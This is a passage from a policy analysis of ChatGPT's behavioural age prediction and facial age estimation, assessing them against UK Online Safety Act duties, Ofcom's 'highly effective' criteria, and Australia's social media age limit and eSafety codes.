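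The assessors also found that children are hard to sort into age groups, because most have too little of a digital record. One provider, Verifymy, inferred age partly from the type of email address. This worked well for school-aged users, but results for people aged 16 to 19 often clustered around 18. Its clients typically discarded those results and used a face scan instead.

John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over its preliminary report and press release. The group repeats its charge that evidence contradicted some of the preliminary report's claims in favour of the technology in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*. For age inference, the trial's own statement of its limits is a more telling criticism than the group's.

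In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can tell from a conversation alone that the user is under 18. They used 1,665 artificial conversations in Chinese, about half of them written as if by minors, and none contained a direct statement of age. The adult conversations were deliberately hard to classify, with people studying for professional exams or asking for help with problems that teenagers also have.

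When the researchers prompted the model to judge users' ages, it missed 11.8% of the minors and wrongly flagged about 18% of the adults (calculated from the published results). They then had the model quote the words behind its conclusion and check that each clue was about the user, not about a child or a memory of school. With this procedure, it missed 9.6% of the minors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults.

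With this procedure, 93.6% of the flagged conversations came from minors, in a test where half the users were minors. If one user in ten were a minor, as on ChatGPT, that figure would drop to about 62% with the same error rates. Another system in the study, a safety filter retrained for the task, was right about 90% of the time when it flagged someone but missed 47% of the minors.

The researchers also gave 40 of the conversations, chosen to include many hard ones, to 50 adult readers. The readers were right 72.6% of the time on average, but only 54.8% on the borderline cases, where guessing would give about 50%. Some conversations evidently contain too little information for anyone to judge.

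These results don't transfer directly to ChatGPT. OpenAI also has the age of the account and its hours of use, which could improve its estimates, and real adults who ask about mortgages are easier to recognise than the adults in this test. But real minors don't write to a researcher's template, and some try to pass as adults. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish how well the method would work on a live platform, and that its output alone should not trigger high-stakes automated decisions.

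### New accounts, shared accounts and imitation

A new account has no history for the software to analyse. Some providers in the Australian trial required a minimum amount of data before estimating a user's age, which avoids guesses based on very little data but leaves the newest accounts without an estimate. A company could lower its published error rate by leaving these accounts out. A pupil who opens an account ten days before an exam and stops using it afterwards might never appear in the figures, although she used the adult version the whole time.

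Shared accounts cause a different problem because no single age estimate is correct. If a mother and her 14-year-old son use one login, the teen version wrongly restricts her and the adult version leaves him without teen protections. If she appeals and verifies her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so her son gets the adult version even if his writing clearly suggests he is a minor. Verifymy treated patterns of shared or family device use as a sign that an account belonged to a minor. This protects more children but also affects adults who lend a child their tablet.

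Some users will also imitate adults. The Australian assessors call a deliberately misleading digital record a "false legend". They concluded that a convincing one takes considerable effort to create and is unlikely to be a threat on a large scale, and they rated the likelihood of simulated adult behaviour as low to moderate. The evidence for these conclusions is unclear. Their report says in one place that they did no functional or adversarial testing, and in another that they ran controlled test accounts with misleading patterns, but it gives no success rates for those accounts.

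Fooling a single chatbot is probably easier than faking a whole digital record, including a credit history. A teenager only needs to enter an adult birth date and be a little careful about what he types. But being careful means avoiding homework questions, and homework is one of the main reasons teenagers use ChatGPT. Borrowing an older brother's account may be simpler.

Watching an account for longer makes it harder for a user to keep pretending to be a different age, but it also delays the estimate and creates a fuller record of the user's behaviour. A missed-minor rate measured only on teenagers who behave naturally will be too low for a service where some teenagers hide their age.

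### How facial age estimation compares

A clear advantage of face scans over inference is that outsiders can test them on a large set of photographs of people whose ages they know. According to *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the first large independent trial of this kind and released its latest results in 2025. But photographs of children close to the age cutoffs are hard to obtain, and poor lighting or an awkward camera angle can make results worse in real use than in a laboratory.

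*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites NIST's 2024 results, in which even the best algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by an average of three to five years. Newer algorithms may do better. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) concluded that age estimation "can be done" in Australia and that companies were deploying it effectively. These are findings about feasibility rather than error rates.

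An average error in years can be roughly converted into the share of minors who would pass as adults. If the average error is three years and estimates form a bell curve around the true age, a person six months short of 18 has a 45% chance of passing as 18 or over, and a child of 13 and a half has a 12% chance. Among equal numbers of minors at each age from 13 to 17, about 27% would pass. This is more than double the 12% reported for ChatGPT, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because ChatGPT's may include teenagers who gave their real age.

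Services that use face scans can reduce this error with a buffer, such as requiring an estimated age of at least 25 to treat someone as over 18. Under the same assumptions, only about 1% of the minors would pass, but 79% of 22-year-olds would fail and need another way to prove their age.

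## Judging it under the UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 sets a high standard for age checks, but only certain services have to meet it, and only for certain kinds of content. As the law stands in December 2026, OpenAI probably doesn't have to meet it for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. New regulations or a new ChatGPT feature could change that. Age prediction would then have difficulty meeting the standard, partly because OpenAI has published so little evidence that it works.

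### When the Act covers a chatbot

The Act covers chatbots that fit one of the three types of service Ofcom describes in its guide for chatbot providers. Each type has different duties, and the Act has no separate category for chatbots.

| What the chatbot does | Type of service | Must it use highly effective age assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches more than one website or database | Search service | No |
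| Lets users share content with other users | User-to-user service | Only if it allows certain harmful content |
| Publishes pornographic images, video or audio | Pornography provider | Yes, before anyone sees the material |
| None of these | Outside the Act | No |

ChatGPT can search the web, and its users can share conversations with each other, so it appears to be both a search service and a user-to-user service. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) says companies do not have to use highly effective age assurance for web search. They must minimise children's exposure to pornography, but can choose how. Google and Bing apply more protective settings when they infer that a user is a child, which is close to what OpenAI does.

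User-to-user services have stricter duties. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to keep children away from pornography and from suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content. A company whose terms allow any of this content must use highly effective age assurance. If its terms prohibit all of it, the Act doesn't require such a check, but Ofcom's code of practice still recommends one where the company can't remove banned material. The code similarly recommends one for services that allow less severe material, such as bullying or dangerous challenges, and have a medium or high risk of it.

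OpenAI can't easily avoid these duties by arguing that children don't use ChatGPT, because Ofcom expects most services without highly effective age checks to count as likely to attract children. OpenAI's minimum age of 13 doesn't change this. The Act doesn't require companies to enforce their own age limits with highly effective checks, but they must apply those limits consistently.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the user-to-user duties cover. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, raises the question of whether a chatbot's own output is regulated content. Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT how to lose weight fast and posts the answer in a group chat. The duties cover the post because one user shared it with others, but they may not cover the answer he read alone. If they don't, the conversations that worry parents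 most, the long private ones about feelings, fall outside the duty to use highly effective age checks.

### Erotica without pictures

A service that itself publishes pornography must use highly effective age assurance before a visitor can see any of it. This duty, in Part 5 of the Act, came into force in January 2025 and covers pornography generated by a chatbot. But section 79 excludes text-only content from its definition of the material, so Ofcom's guide refers to "pornographic images, video or audio". The definition of pornography in the user-to-user duties has the same exception.

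OpenAI's planned adult mode would have offered written erotica but no erotic images, audio or video. The pornography duty would not have applied to that version, so treating a 15-year-old as an adult would not have breached it. A small change, such as letting ChatGPT read the scenes aloud, would probably have made the duty apply.

The government intends to close this gap. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a June statement to Parliament from the science and technology department, sets out restrictions that make no exception for text. General-purpose chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction. Chatbots that exist mainly to offer users a sexual relationship would be closed to under-18s.

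None of this is in force. The government could act under section 214A, which Parliament added to the Online Safety Act in 2026. It lets ministers restrict children's access to a whole service or a single feature, so they could use it for a rule about adult mode. The department promised regulations on social media by the end of 2026 and further ones by June 2027, but did not say whether the second set would cover chatbots.

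What would count as proof is also undecided. The June statement lists inference as a form of age assurance. But a user hasn't proved her age, in the ordinary sense of the word, if the software rates her as an adult because she is online during school hours. If OpenAI revives adult mode, it should expect to need a selfie or document check for British users.

### Standalone chatbots and illegal content

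The Act still does not cover a standalone chatbot that has no web search, sharing or pornography. This limit became obvious in early 2026 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Ofcom was investigating the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had created. In early February, Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over the standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

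Parliament responded with a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Before the bill passed, the law firm CMS explained that the power would let ministers amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, without a new Act, to deal with illegal AI-generated content.

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use it. According to the culture department's announcement, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026), people have until 26 January 2027 to respond, and regulations should follow later that year. Ministers want views on which services to cover, including image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers in scope would have to work out how likely their service is to produce such content and make it less likely to do so. Ofcom could fine providers that don't comply up to £18 million or 10% of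 qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

These proposals concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide. A company can meet such a duty without knowing anyone's age, because its chatbot must not produce this material for any user. The consultation therefore does not propose age checks. It also would not cover romantic role play that is legal for adults but unsuitable for a 14-year-old. Any rule about that would have to come from section 214A or a new law.

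### What "highly effective" means

If OpenAI did have to use highly effective age assurance, the Act's definitions would not exclude age prediction. They treat any measure designed to estimate a user's age as age estimation, and they rule out only self-declaration with nothing to back it up. The difficulty lies in showing that the method is highly effective at telling whether a particular user is a child. Ofcom judges this by four criteria:

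- **Technical accuracy:** how well the method determines ages in tests
- **Robustness:** how well it works in real conditions, including when users try to get round it
- **Reliability:** whether its results are consistent and rest on trustworthy evidence
- **Fairness:** whether it avoids bias against particular groups of people

Ofcom attaches no pass mark to any of them. Companies get more practical help from Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance*, which lists methods that are capable of meeting the standard and methods that aren't. There are seven on the first list:

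1. Photo-ID matching, such as comparing a passport with a live selfie
2. Facial age estimation
3. Open banking, in which the user's bank confirms that they are over 18
4. Digital identity services, which verify someone once and then confirm their age to other services
5. Credit card checks, which work because only adults can hold a credit card in the UK
6. Mobile network checks, which ask the operator whether the number has child restrictions on it
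7. Email-based age estimation, which looks at where else someone has used an email address, for example with a bank or an energy supplier

The second list includes self-declaration. Regula, which sells identity checks, notes that the list also includes terms and conditions that merely say users must be adults.

A check on the first list can still fail. In Ofcom's July study, five social media services put adult content behind a check, and four of them used face scans without a "challenge age", Ofcom's term for a buffer above 18. Most of the dating services in the study had the same weakness. Just over one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds visited the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, and Ofcom concluded that the dating services' checks needed improvement. Ofcom would have the same questions about OpenAI's selfie check, including whether it uses a challenge age.

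Behavioural inference is on neither list. Ofcom says the first list is not exhaustive, so a company may use another method if it can show that the method meets the criteria.

Ofcom evidently doesn't object to inference as such, because email-based estimation also infers a user's age from records about them, without checking a face or a document. But those records, such as years of electricity bills paid using the same email address, come from outside the service, and the software can find them within seconds of sign-up. ChatGPT has to rely on the user's own conversations and habits, which it can gather only after the user has started using it.

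### Why Ofcom doubts "declare, then infer"

Four of the nine social media services in the July study used a method much like OpenAI's. Users stated an age, and in-house software then analysed their activity to decide whether they were really adults. The other five let people use most of the service without a check and asked for one only when someone tried to open adult content. Ofcom withheld the services' names.

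Ofcom first objected to inference because it works only after a child has started using the service. For that reason, Ofcom concluded in January 2025 that inference couldn't work for pornography sites and others devoted to harmful material. It accepted that inference might have a role on services open to children, but in April 2025 it kept inference off its list because the evidence was too limited. Ofcom told companies that still wanted to use inference to consider how to show that it detects a significant proportion of children, how long detection takes, and how they protect children in the meantime.

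The July report is stricter about the last of these. Companies must apply protections to every user they haven't determined to be an adult. That includes users the software has not yet classified, even if they have given an adult birth date.

Ofcom also tried to measure how well the four services detected their child users by asking each company how many users it applied child protections to and comparing the answers with its own estimates of how many children use the service. The companies' figures did not consistently match the estimates, and in some cases were consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users.

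This comparison is rough because Ofcom's estimates include people who use a service without logging in, while the companies mostly counted accounts. That difference could explain part of the gap. Ofcom also doesn't give the size of the gap, so outsiders can't judge how serious it is.

The comparison also favours the companies, because wrongly restricted adults can offset the children a service misses. Suppose a service has 100 child users, misses 12 of them and wrongly restricts 45 adults. It applies child protections to 133 people, so a simple count shows no shortfall, although 12 children are unprotected. If another service with 100 child users restricts only 70 people, it must be missing at least 30 children, plus one more for every adult among the 70. After allowing for logged-out users, the shortfall is therefore the minimum number of children that a service is missing.

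Ofcom's surveys are less useful for judging age inference. In spring 2025, before the duties began, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% at the end of the year. Weak age checks may be one reason the share didn't fall, but weak moderation or software that recommends harmful posts to children would have the same effect.

Despite these gaps in its evidence, Ofcom told companies to replace inference with a method capable of being highly effective, or supplement it with one, unless they have reliable evidence that their use of inference is itself highly effective and complies with data protection law. This puts the burden of proof on the company rather than on Ofcom.

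No enforcement decision has yet tested how much evidence is enough. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Ofcom opened an investigation in July into whether TikTok's age checks effectively keep children from harmful content. In September Ofcom (2026) began investigating Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, over its age checks. A service can therefore be investigated even if it has age checks, but neither case has produced a ruling on how accurate those checks must be.

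### ChatGPT against the four criteria

Ofcom has not publicly assessed ChatGPT's age prediction, but the method is similar enough to the one Ofcom studied that the same doubts apply.

OpenAI has published no test results on technical accuracy. If the system misses 12% of minors, as the press reported, it detects 88%, which might well count as a "significant proportion" of children. But that figure is of little use to a regulator who doesn't know which users it covers. Ofcom also wants to know how long detection takes, and OpenAI says it can take up to two weeks. A child who opens an account during a crisis may have had all the important conversations before the system detects that they are a minor.

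Robustness is probably the weakest point. A child can enter a false birth date, which leaves the behavioural estimate as the only safeguard. The four social media services told Ofcom that they may ask for a further check when a user's behaviour doesn't fit their stated age. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, ChatGPT didn't ask for one even when users whose stated age was 19 said they were 13.

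Reliability depends on the evidence and the consistency of the results. Hours of use and topics of conversation are much weaker evidence than a bank's record of a birth date. OpenAI also keeps refining its model, so an account could get a different estimate next month even if the user's behaviour stays the same. That need not be a fault if OpenAI tests each version before release, as some companies in Ofcom's study do with their own systems, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it does.

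Fairness tests of face scans typically compare error rates by sex and skin tone. With ChatGPT's age prediction, the adults most at risk of being misclassified as under 18 are probably those whose conversations resemble a teenager's, such as people with learning disabilities, people learning English, and adults who have gone back to school. OpenAI has published no error rates for any of these groups. The fallback check reduces the harm, since Ofcom's list includes both selfies and identity documents, but not every adult in the teen version can use it.

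The number of successful appeals would be useful evidence here, but OpenAI keeps it private. Only six of the 32 services in Ofcom's study supplied such a number, and many had no appeal process.

OpenAI could answer some of these points by giving Ofcom test results in confidence, as the social media companies did with their user numbers. Better test results wouldn't solve the problem of new accounts, though. A user who enters an adult birth date seems to start in the adult version, whereas Ofcom expects protections for anyone the company hasn't yet determined to be an adult. OpenAI says weaker protections apply in the meantime but hasn't listed them. It could start every new British account in the teen version, but adults, including those who pay for ChatGPT, would then have to send a selfie or wait up to two weeks for the adult version.

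### The platforms' reply

The social media companies' main arguments to Ofcom for inference were that it lets them adapt the whole service to a user's age, and that it is better for privacy and more proportionate than the alternatives.

The first argument is stronger for ChatGPT than for a social network. A social network can put a labelled video behind an age check without changing anything else. Much of the difference in the teen version of ChatGPT is in how it responds, even in conversations that start with an ordinary topic like algebra. OpenAI can't make that change only for people who ask to see adult content, so it needs some idea of every user's age.

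That is a good reason to want an age estimate for everyone, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and Ofcom's doubts are about accuracy. OpenAI has reportedly defended its system by saying it performs to industry standards, but that won't reassure Ofcom, which has serious doubts about the industry's models.

The privacy argument is less convincing. The five services that check age only before showing adult content also cited privacy as a reason, but they collect age data from few users, whereas inferring age requires the company to analyse everyone's activity.

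### The under-16 restrictions

On 15 June 2026 the government announced that it would ban under-16s from certain social media services. Ministers are using section 214A for this too, and laid the first regulations before Parliament on 8 December. *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the restrictions should take effect on 26 May 2027, once Parliament has approved them. Companies will have to use "highly effective age checks" to keep under-16s out. Messaging, music, educational and exercise apps are exempt.

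Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms initial 11 social media sites* lists the 11 services the government has named so far: X, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit, Twitch, Threads, Discord and Pinterest. None is a chatbot. Ofcom will publish the full list in May 2027, but ChatGPT is unlikely to be on it, because the government said in June that it would not age-gate general-purpose chatbots. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), which announced the regulations, also describes the change as raising the age for social media accounts.

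The ban is still relevant to ChatGPT because it has led Ofcom to say more about inference. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, wrote to the government the day after the June announcement. Griffiths (2026) noted that some platforms had relied on inference to comply with Australia's age limit, but that the evidence did not yet show it could deliver an effective, privacy-preserving ban in the UK. He also warned that some services would need to apply age thresholds at both 16 and 18. ChatGPT's age prediction only estimates whether a user is under 18, so OpenAI would need another method or a new model to identify users under 16.

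Ofcom then published *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom found four methods that can reliably show whether someone is 16 or over: photo-ID matching, bank checks, digital identity services and facial age estimation. Facial age estimation can be wrong by a few years, so Ofcom suggests backing it up with a second method. Ofcom estimates that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID and about 90% have a bank account.

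Credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based estimation are on the list for age 18 but not on this one. They can show only that someone is an adult. A 16-year-old can't have a credit card, so a credit card check can't distinguish a 16-year-old from a 12-year-old. Ofcom also judged parental consent ineffective for establishing age.

Ofcom allows platforms to infer from past activity that some users are adults, although behavioural inference is not among the four methods. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) gives examples of accounts whose owners may not need a check, including those open for more than 16 years or with a credit card attached. One social media service in Ofcom's July study treated an account opened before 2012 as a sign that its owner was an adult.

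These inferences are much stronger than ChatGPT's. Someone who opened an account more than 16 years ago must now be over 16, and the main risk is that a child has since taken the account over. Although an old account suggests that its owner is an adult, the platform still has to check everyone else, because a newer account could belong to an adult or a child.

OpenAI could use similar evidence to exempt some adults from taking a selfie, such as those who pay for ChatGPT with a credit card. Account age can't prove that a user is at least 18 until November 2040, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

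## Judging it under Australia's social media age limit and chatbot codes

Australia has two sets of rules that call for age checks, and eSafety enforces both. The first bars children under 16 from holding social media accounts and doesn't cover ChatGPT. The second, which does, keeps under-18s away from pornography, self-harm material and similar content. Whether OpenAI has to check ages under the second set depends on how likely children are to get such content from the chatbot.

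| | Social media age limit | Codes on age-restricted material |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 10 December 2025 | 9 March 2026 for chatbots |
| Age line | 16 | 18 |
| Whom it protects | Children who ordinarily live in Australia | Any child using the service in Australia |
| What a minor loses | The account | Access to the restricted material |
| Standard for the check | Reasonable steps | Appropriate age assurance |

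### Which services the age limit covers

The age limit applies to services whose sole purpose, or a significant one, is social interaction between users, and that let users connect with each other and post material. About a month before the start date, eSafety's *Platforms on notice to comply with Social Media Minimum Age* named nine of them: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, X, YouTube, Kick and Reddit.

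ChatGPT is not on that list, and it doesn't fit the definition well. A pupil who asks it about a chemistry problem is interacting with software rather than another user. She can share the answer with a friend, but few people use ChatGPT mainly for that.

This could change, because eSafety expects every platform to reassess its position when it adds features or people start using it differently. If OpenAI added a public feed where users followed each other and commented on posts, it would have to consider whether social interaction had become a significant purpose. Clayton Utz's *Social media age restrictions eSafety Commissioner provides regulatory guidance* points companies to an online eSafety tool for working through this question. The law firm also notes that the government calls its rules on exempt services "not set and forget", so the minister may revise them as technology changes.

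In December 2025 Reddit challenged the age limit in Australia's High Court, disputing that it should apply to Reddit. It argued that the law burdens political communication and that people come to Reddit to discuss subjects, not to socialise. The second argument could matter to a chatbot company that adds a discussion forum. Neither argument concerns how accurate an age check must be.

### What counts as reasonable steps

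eSafety published its guidance on reasonable steps in September 2025. Platforms need "a sufficient level of confidence" about a user's age, according to Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages*, but there is no legally enforceable standard of accuracy and no need to check everyone again.

This makes age inference useful in the layered approach that eSafety recommends. A platform can use inference to decide whom to check, then use a stronger method to settle the doubtful cases. It has little reason to ask for a selfie from a man who has had his Facebook account since 2009. But if an account lists a birth year of 1990, and its owner's friends are all in Year 8 and have just wished her a happy 13th birthday, the platform can ask her for a selfie, remove the account if she fails the check, and try to stop her from opening another.

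eSafety doesn't accept self-declaration on its own, and its research shows why. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) reports that 80% of Australian children aged 8 to 12 were using social media, although most services had a minimum age of 13. Of the children surveyed in that age group who had an account, 80% had never had one shut down because of their age. Many platforms already had tools for spotting likely children at the time, but eSafety found that the accuracy of these tools usually went unassessed. This suggests that a company can't meet the standard merely by having inference software.

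The law also bars a platform from making government ID the only way to prove age, so it must offer an alternative, such as a face scan. OpenAI's fallback check could meet this condition, since Persona accepts selfies as well as documents. But Persona asks for a selfie, a document or both depending on the country, and requiring a document from every Australian would break the rule if ChatGPT were covered.

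### The first year of the age limit

Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to Australian under-16s in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The company cited its "proactive AI enforcement", reporting tools for parents and stronger blocks on repeat sign-ups.

Converting this figure into a missed-minor rate requires knowing how many under-16s kept their accounts. The figure also counts accounts rather than children, so a 14-year-old who loses a Facebook account, an Instagram account and then a replacement Instagram account adds three to the total. Some removed accounts may also have belonged to people over 16 whom the software misjudged.

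South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) cites a British study in which 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were using social media three months after the ban began. The share of children the platforms missed may be lower, because the law restricts accounts rather than viewing. If a child watches YouTube without logging in, neither the child nor YouTube breaks a rule. Other children may be using a parent's account or have moved to a service the ban doesn't cover. Even so, such a high figure suggests that the ban isn't working as intended.

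The government responded in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026) reports that it would double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million. In September, GMJ News' *Australia Tightens Social Media Enforcement With $99 Million Penalties* (2026) described the increase as already made.

The government also planned to let eSafety compel companies to provide evidence of what they have done to keep under-16s out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026). This power may matter more than the larger penalty for companies that infer users' ages. An official can open an account to see whether a website asks for identification, but usually only the company can show how many children its software catches and how long it takes.

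eSafety is investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat comply with the age limit. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, according to Smalley (2026), in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16*. The communications minister, Anika Wells, acknowledged Meta's progress that week but said there were "still far too many kids on social media". The outcome should show how much weight eSafety gives to AI detection when many children remain. For now, the clearest official criticism of relying on inference under the Australian limit comes from Ofcom, which has to enforce a similar ban in Britain.

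### Whether ChatGPT's method would satisfy the age limit

If the age limit did cover ChatGPT, age prediction alone would probably not be enough. It has no cutoff at 16, and it can take up to two weeks to identify a child who already has an account. The child then keeps the account and gets the teen version, whereas the Australian law requires the platform to remove the account.

Inference with a fallback check would have a good chance of complying if OpenAI fixed those problems. This resembles the layered approach, and because there is no fixed accuracy standard, a moderate error rate would not automatically break the law. But eSafety would look at what OpenAI did with the evidence it had. When testers told ChatGPT that they were 13, it did not ask them to prove their age. A platform that ignored such a statement would struggle to argue that it took reasonable steps.

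### What the chatbot codes restrict

The second set of rules consists of industry codes, which trade associations draft and eSafety registers if it considers them adequate. Companies must follow a registered code whether or not they helped write it.

In April 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the associations that their draft codes did not yet protect the community enough. In June, one of her main concerns was that the measures for AI companions did not cover those inside social networks and messaging services. She registered the last six codes, including those that cover chatbots, on 9 September 2025, and they took effect six months later.

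For generative AI, the codes restrict five kinds of material:

- online pornography
- high-impact sexually explicit material
- self-harm material, which includes content encouraging suicide or disordered eating
- high-impact violence
- instructions for violence

The codes largely follow Australia's classification scheme for films and games, which reserves R18+ and X18+ material for adults. They therefore restrict less than the teen version of ChatGPT does. A chatbot that plays the boyfriend of a 14-year-old user without sexual content may not produce anything the codes restrict, but OpenAI restricts such role play for teenagers.

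The UK's pornography duty excludes text, but eSafety says Australia's codes cover text-based companion chatbots and can apply to sexually explicit conversations between a chatbot and a child. The codes would therefore almost certainly have covered OpenAI's shelved adult mode, even though it was limited to text.

### Whether ChatGPT has to check ages

Press reports differ on what the codes require of ChatGPT. According to AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids*, lower-risk services such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot need safeguards but not age verification. Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites* lists ChatGPT among the services covered and reports that a platform must verify users' ages if it can produce explicit sexual, extremely violent or self-harm content.

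The codes are closer to AAP's account. Most rules for stand-alone generative AI are in eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which has a category for "high impact" generative AI services. According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025), a service in this category must use machine learning to let people produce material, be capable of generating at least one of the five restricted kinds, and have a more than "immaterial" risk of doing so.

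OpenAI would struggle to show that the risk is immaterial. eSafety considers the consequences of generating such material almost always significant, so a company has to show that its service is very unlikely to generate it. The regulator says that even general-purpose services that clearly ban the material usually carry some risk that users will get round the safeguards. It expects such services to filter their training data, users' prompts and the model's answers.

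Being in the category doesn't automatically mean having to check ages. The company assesses how likely Australian children are to generate each kind of material, and the result places the service in one of three tiers:

| Risk | Tier | What the company must do about age |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Check age before the user can generate the material |
| Moderate | 2 | Check age, or build in safeguards that stop the material from being generated |
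| Low | 3 | No age check required |

eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) uses the same scale for companion chatbots inside social networks, with a separate assessment for each kind of material. A service with the sole or main purpose of producing a restricted kind of material goes straight into Tier 1 for that kind. An app that sells itself as an erotic storyteller therefore has to check ages, however good its filters against violence are.

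ChatGPT could be in different tiers for different material. It restricts explicit sexual content for users of all ages, which suggests Tier 2 or 3 for that category. A low risk rating for self-harm would be harder for OpenAI to defend, given the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and the long conversations people have with ChatGPT about their problems. But even in Tier 2, OpenAI could choose safeguards instead of age checks. Those safeguards would have to work for everyone, because a company can't protect only children if it doesn't know which users are children.

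Adult mode would have changed this assessment, because once ChatGPT could write explicit scenes on request, the risk of a child obtaining one would have depended almost entirely on the age check. OpenAI would probably have been in Tier 1 and had to check every Australian user's age before ChatGPT wrote any explicit scenes for them.

Another of the codes covers search engines, including results generated by AI. Since 27 June 2026, it has required search engines to use age assurance for logged-in users, but not for logged-out users. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's web search makes it a search engine under this code. If it does, age prediction fits this requirement well, because the company has to apply safety settings to accounts that are *likely* to belong to children.

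If a company breaks a code, eSafety can direct it to comply. The company doesn't face an immediate fine, but if it ignores the direction, eSafety can seek a penalty in court. The maximum for a company is A$49.5 million (150,000 penalty units of A$330 each). eSafety generally pursues systemic failures rather than isolated incidents, so a filter that regularly fails would matter more than a single sexual conversation with a 16-year-old.

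*After Social Media, Australia Vows Crackdown On AI Services* (Sen, 2026) reports that, a week before the chatbot rules took effect, a review found that more than half of the AI services it examined had not publicly committed to meeting the deadline. This doesn't prove that those companies were unprepared, since some may have relied on safeguards that required no announcement.

### Which age checks the codes accept

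Unlike Ofcom, eSafety has a list of acceptable methods with room for inference on it. The codes give these examples of appropriate age assurance:

1. matching a photo ID
2. estimating age from a face
3. checking a credit card
4. using a digital identity wallet or system
5. having a parent confirm the user's age
6. using AI to estimate age "based on relevant data inputs"
7. relying on a check by another company, such as an age signal

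The sixth item describes what ChatGPT's age prediction does. The list also includes parental confirmation, which is lenient compared with Britain, where Ofcom judged parental consent ineffective for establishing age. Self-declaration alone doesn't qualify, and neither do terms of use that only forbid children to use a service.

Using a listed method doesn't guarantee that a system is good enough. Companies must consider the same four criteria that Ofcom uses, and whether the system's effect on privacy is proportionate. eSafety sets no minimum accuracy, but it tells each company to define the error rates it will accept, based on the risk, the type of service and its users, and to be able to report those rates.

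eSafety's guidance also describes the evidence it expects. Companies should test a method before and during use, and are encouraged to commission outside audits and to simulate attempts by children to get round it. They should compare accuracy for different groups in Australia, including Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and people from other language backgrounds. Where users can't provide the usual proof, a company may consider alternatives such as having a professional or community member vouch for them.

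eSafety also expects companies to offer an accessible and timely appeals process that involves a person, and to give users an alternative to government ID. It may ask how many people complained or appealed over each method and how long their cases took.

The check must happen either before someone enters the service or before they reach the restricted material. eSafety prefers a check at entry for services devoted to such material. If a company can reliably separate the restricted part from the rest, it may check only the people who want to enter that part. A chatbot can therefore answer algebra questions from an unchecked account, as long as it withholds explicit scenes until it has established the user's age.

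### What OpenAI did in Australia

Age prediction was probably already running in Australia when the codes took effect in March 2026, since the European Union was the only exception OpenAI mentioned when it launched the system in January. Accounts the software classified as under 18 got the teen restrictions that applied at the time.

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens worldwide on 18 August, but MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that the company expected full availability in Australia on 8 September. OpenAI's announcement gave no reason for the later date. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens with safety in Australia*, described the product on 19 August as already launched there, so some Australian teenagers may have had it before September.

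OpenAI's help article on age prediction has no separate rules for Australia. It says some users may see a "required age-verification notice" with a deadline, but doesn't specify which countries or accounts this applies to.

### Whether age prediction satisfies the codes

OpenAI can probably comply for ChatGPT as it stands without relying on age prediction. If the chatbot belongs in Tier 2 or 3, good safeguards for all users are enough, and the teen version is an additional protection. Compliance then depends on how reliably ChatGPT refuses to produce restricted material, not on how accurately OpenAI estimates age. This conclusion depends on the risk assessment, which eSafety may ask to see.

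In Tier 1, inference alone could qualify in principle, because the codes list AI-based estimation as acceptable. The main difficulty would be timing. If adult mode were available and a new user with an adult birth date asked for an explicit scene on her first day, OpenAI would have three choices. It could trust the birth date, which amounts to self-declaration and is not acceptable. It could withhold the scene until the software had enough evidence, which might take two weeks. Or it could ask for a selfie straight away.

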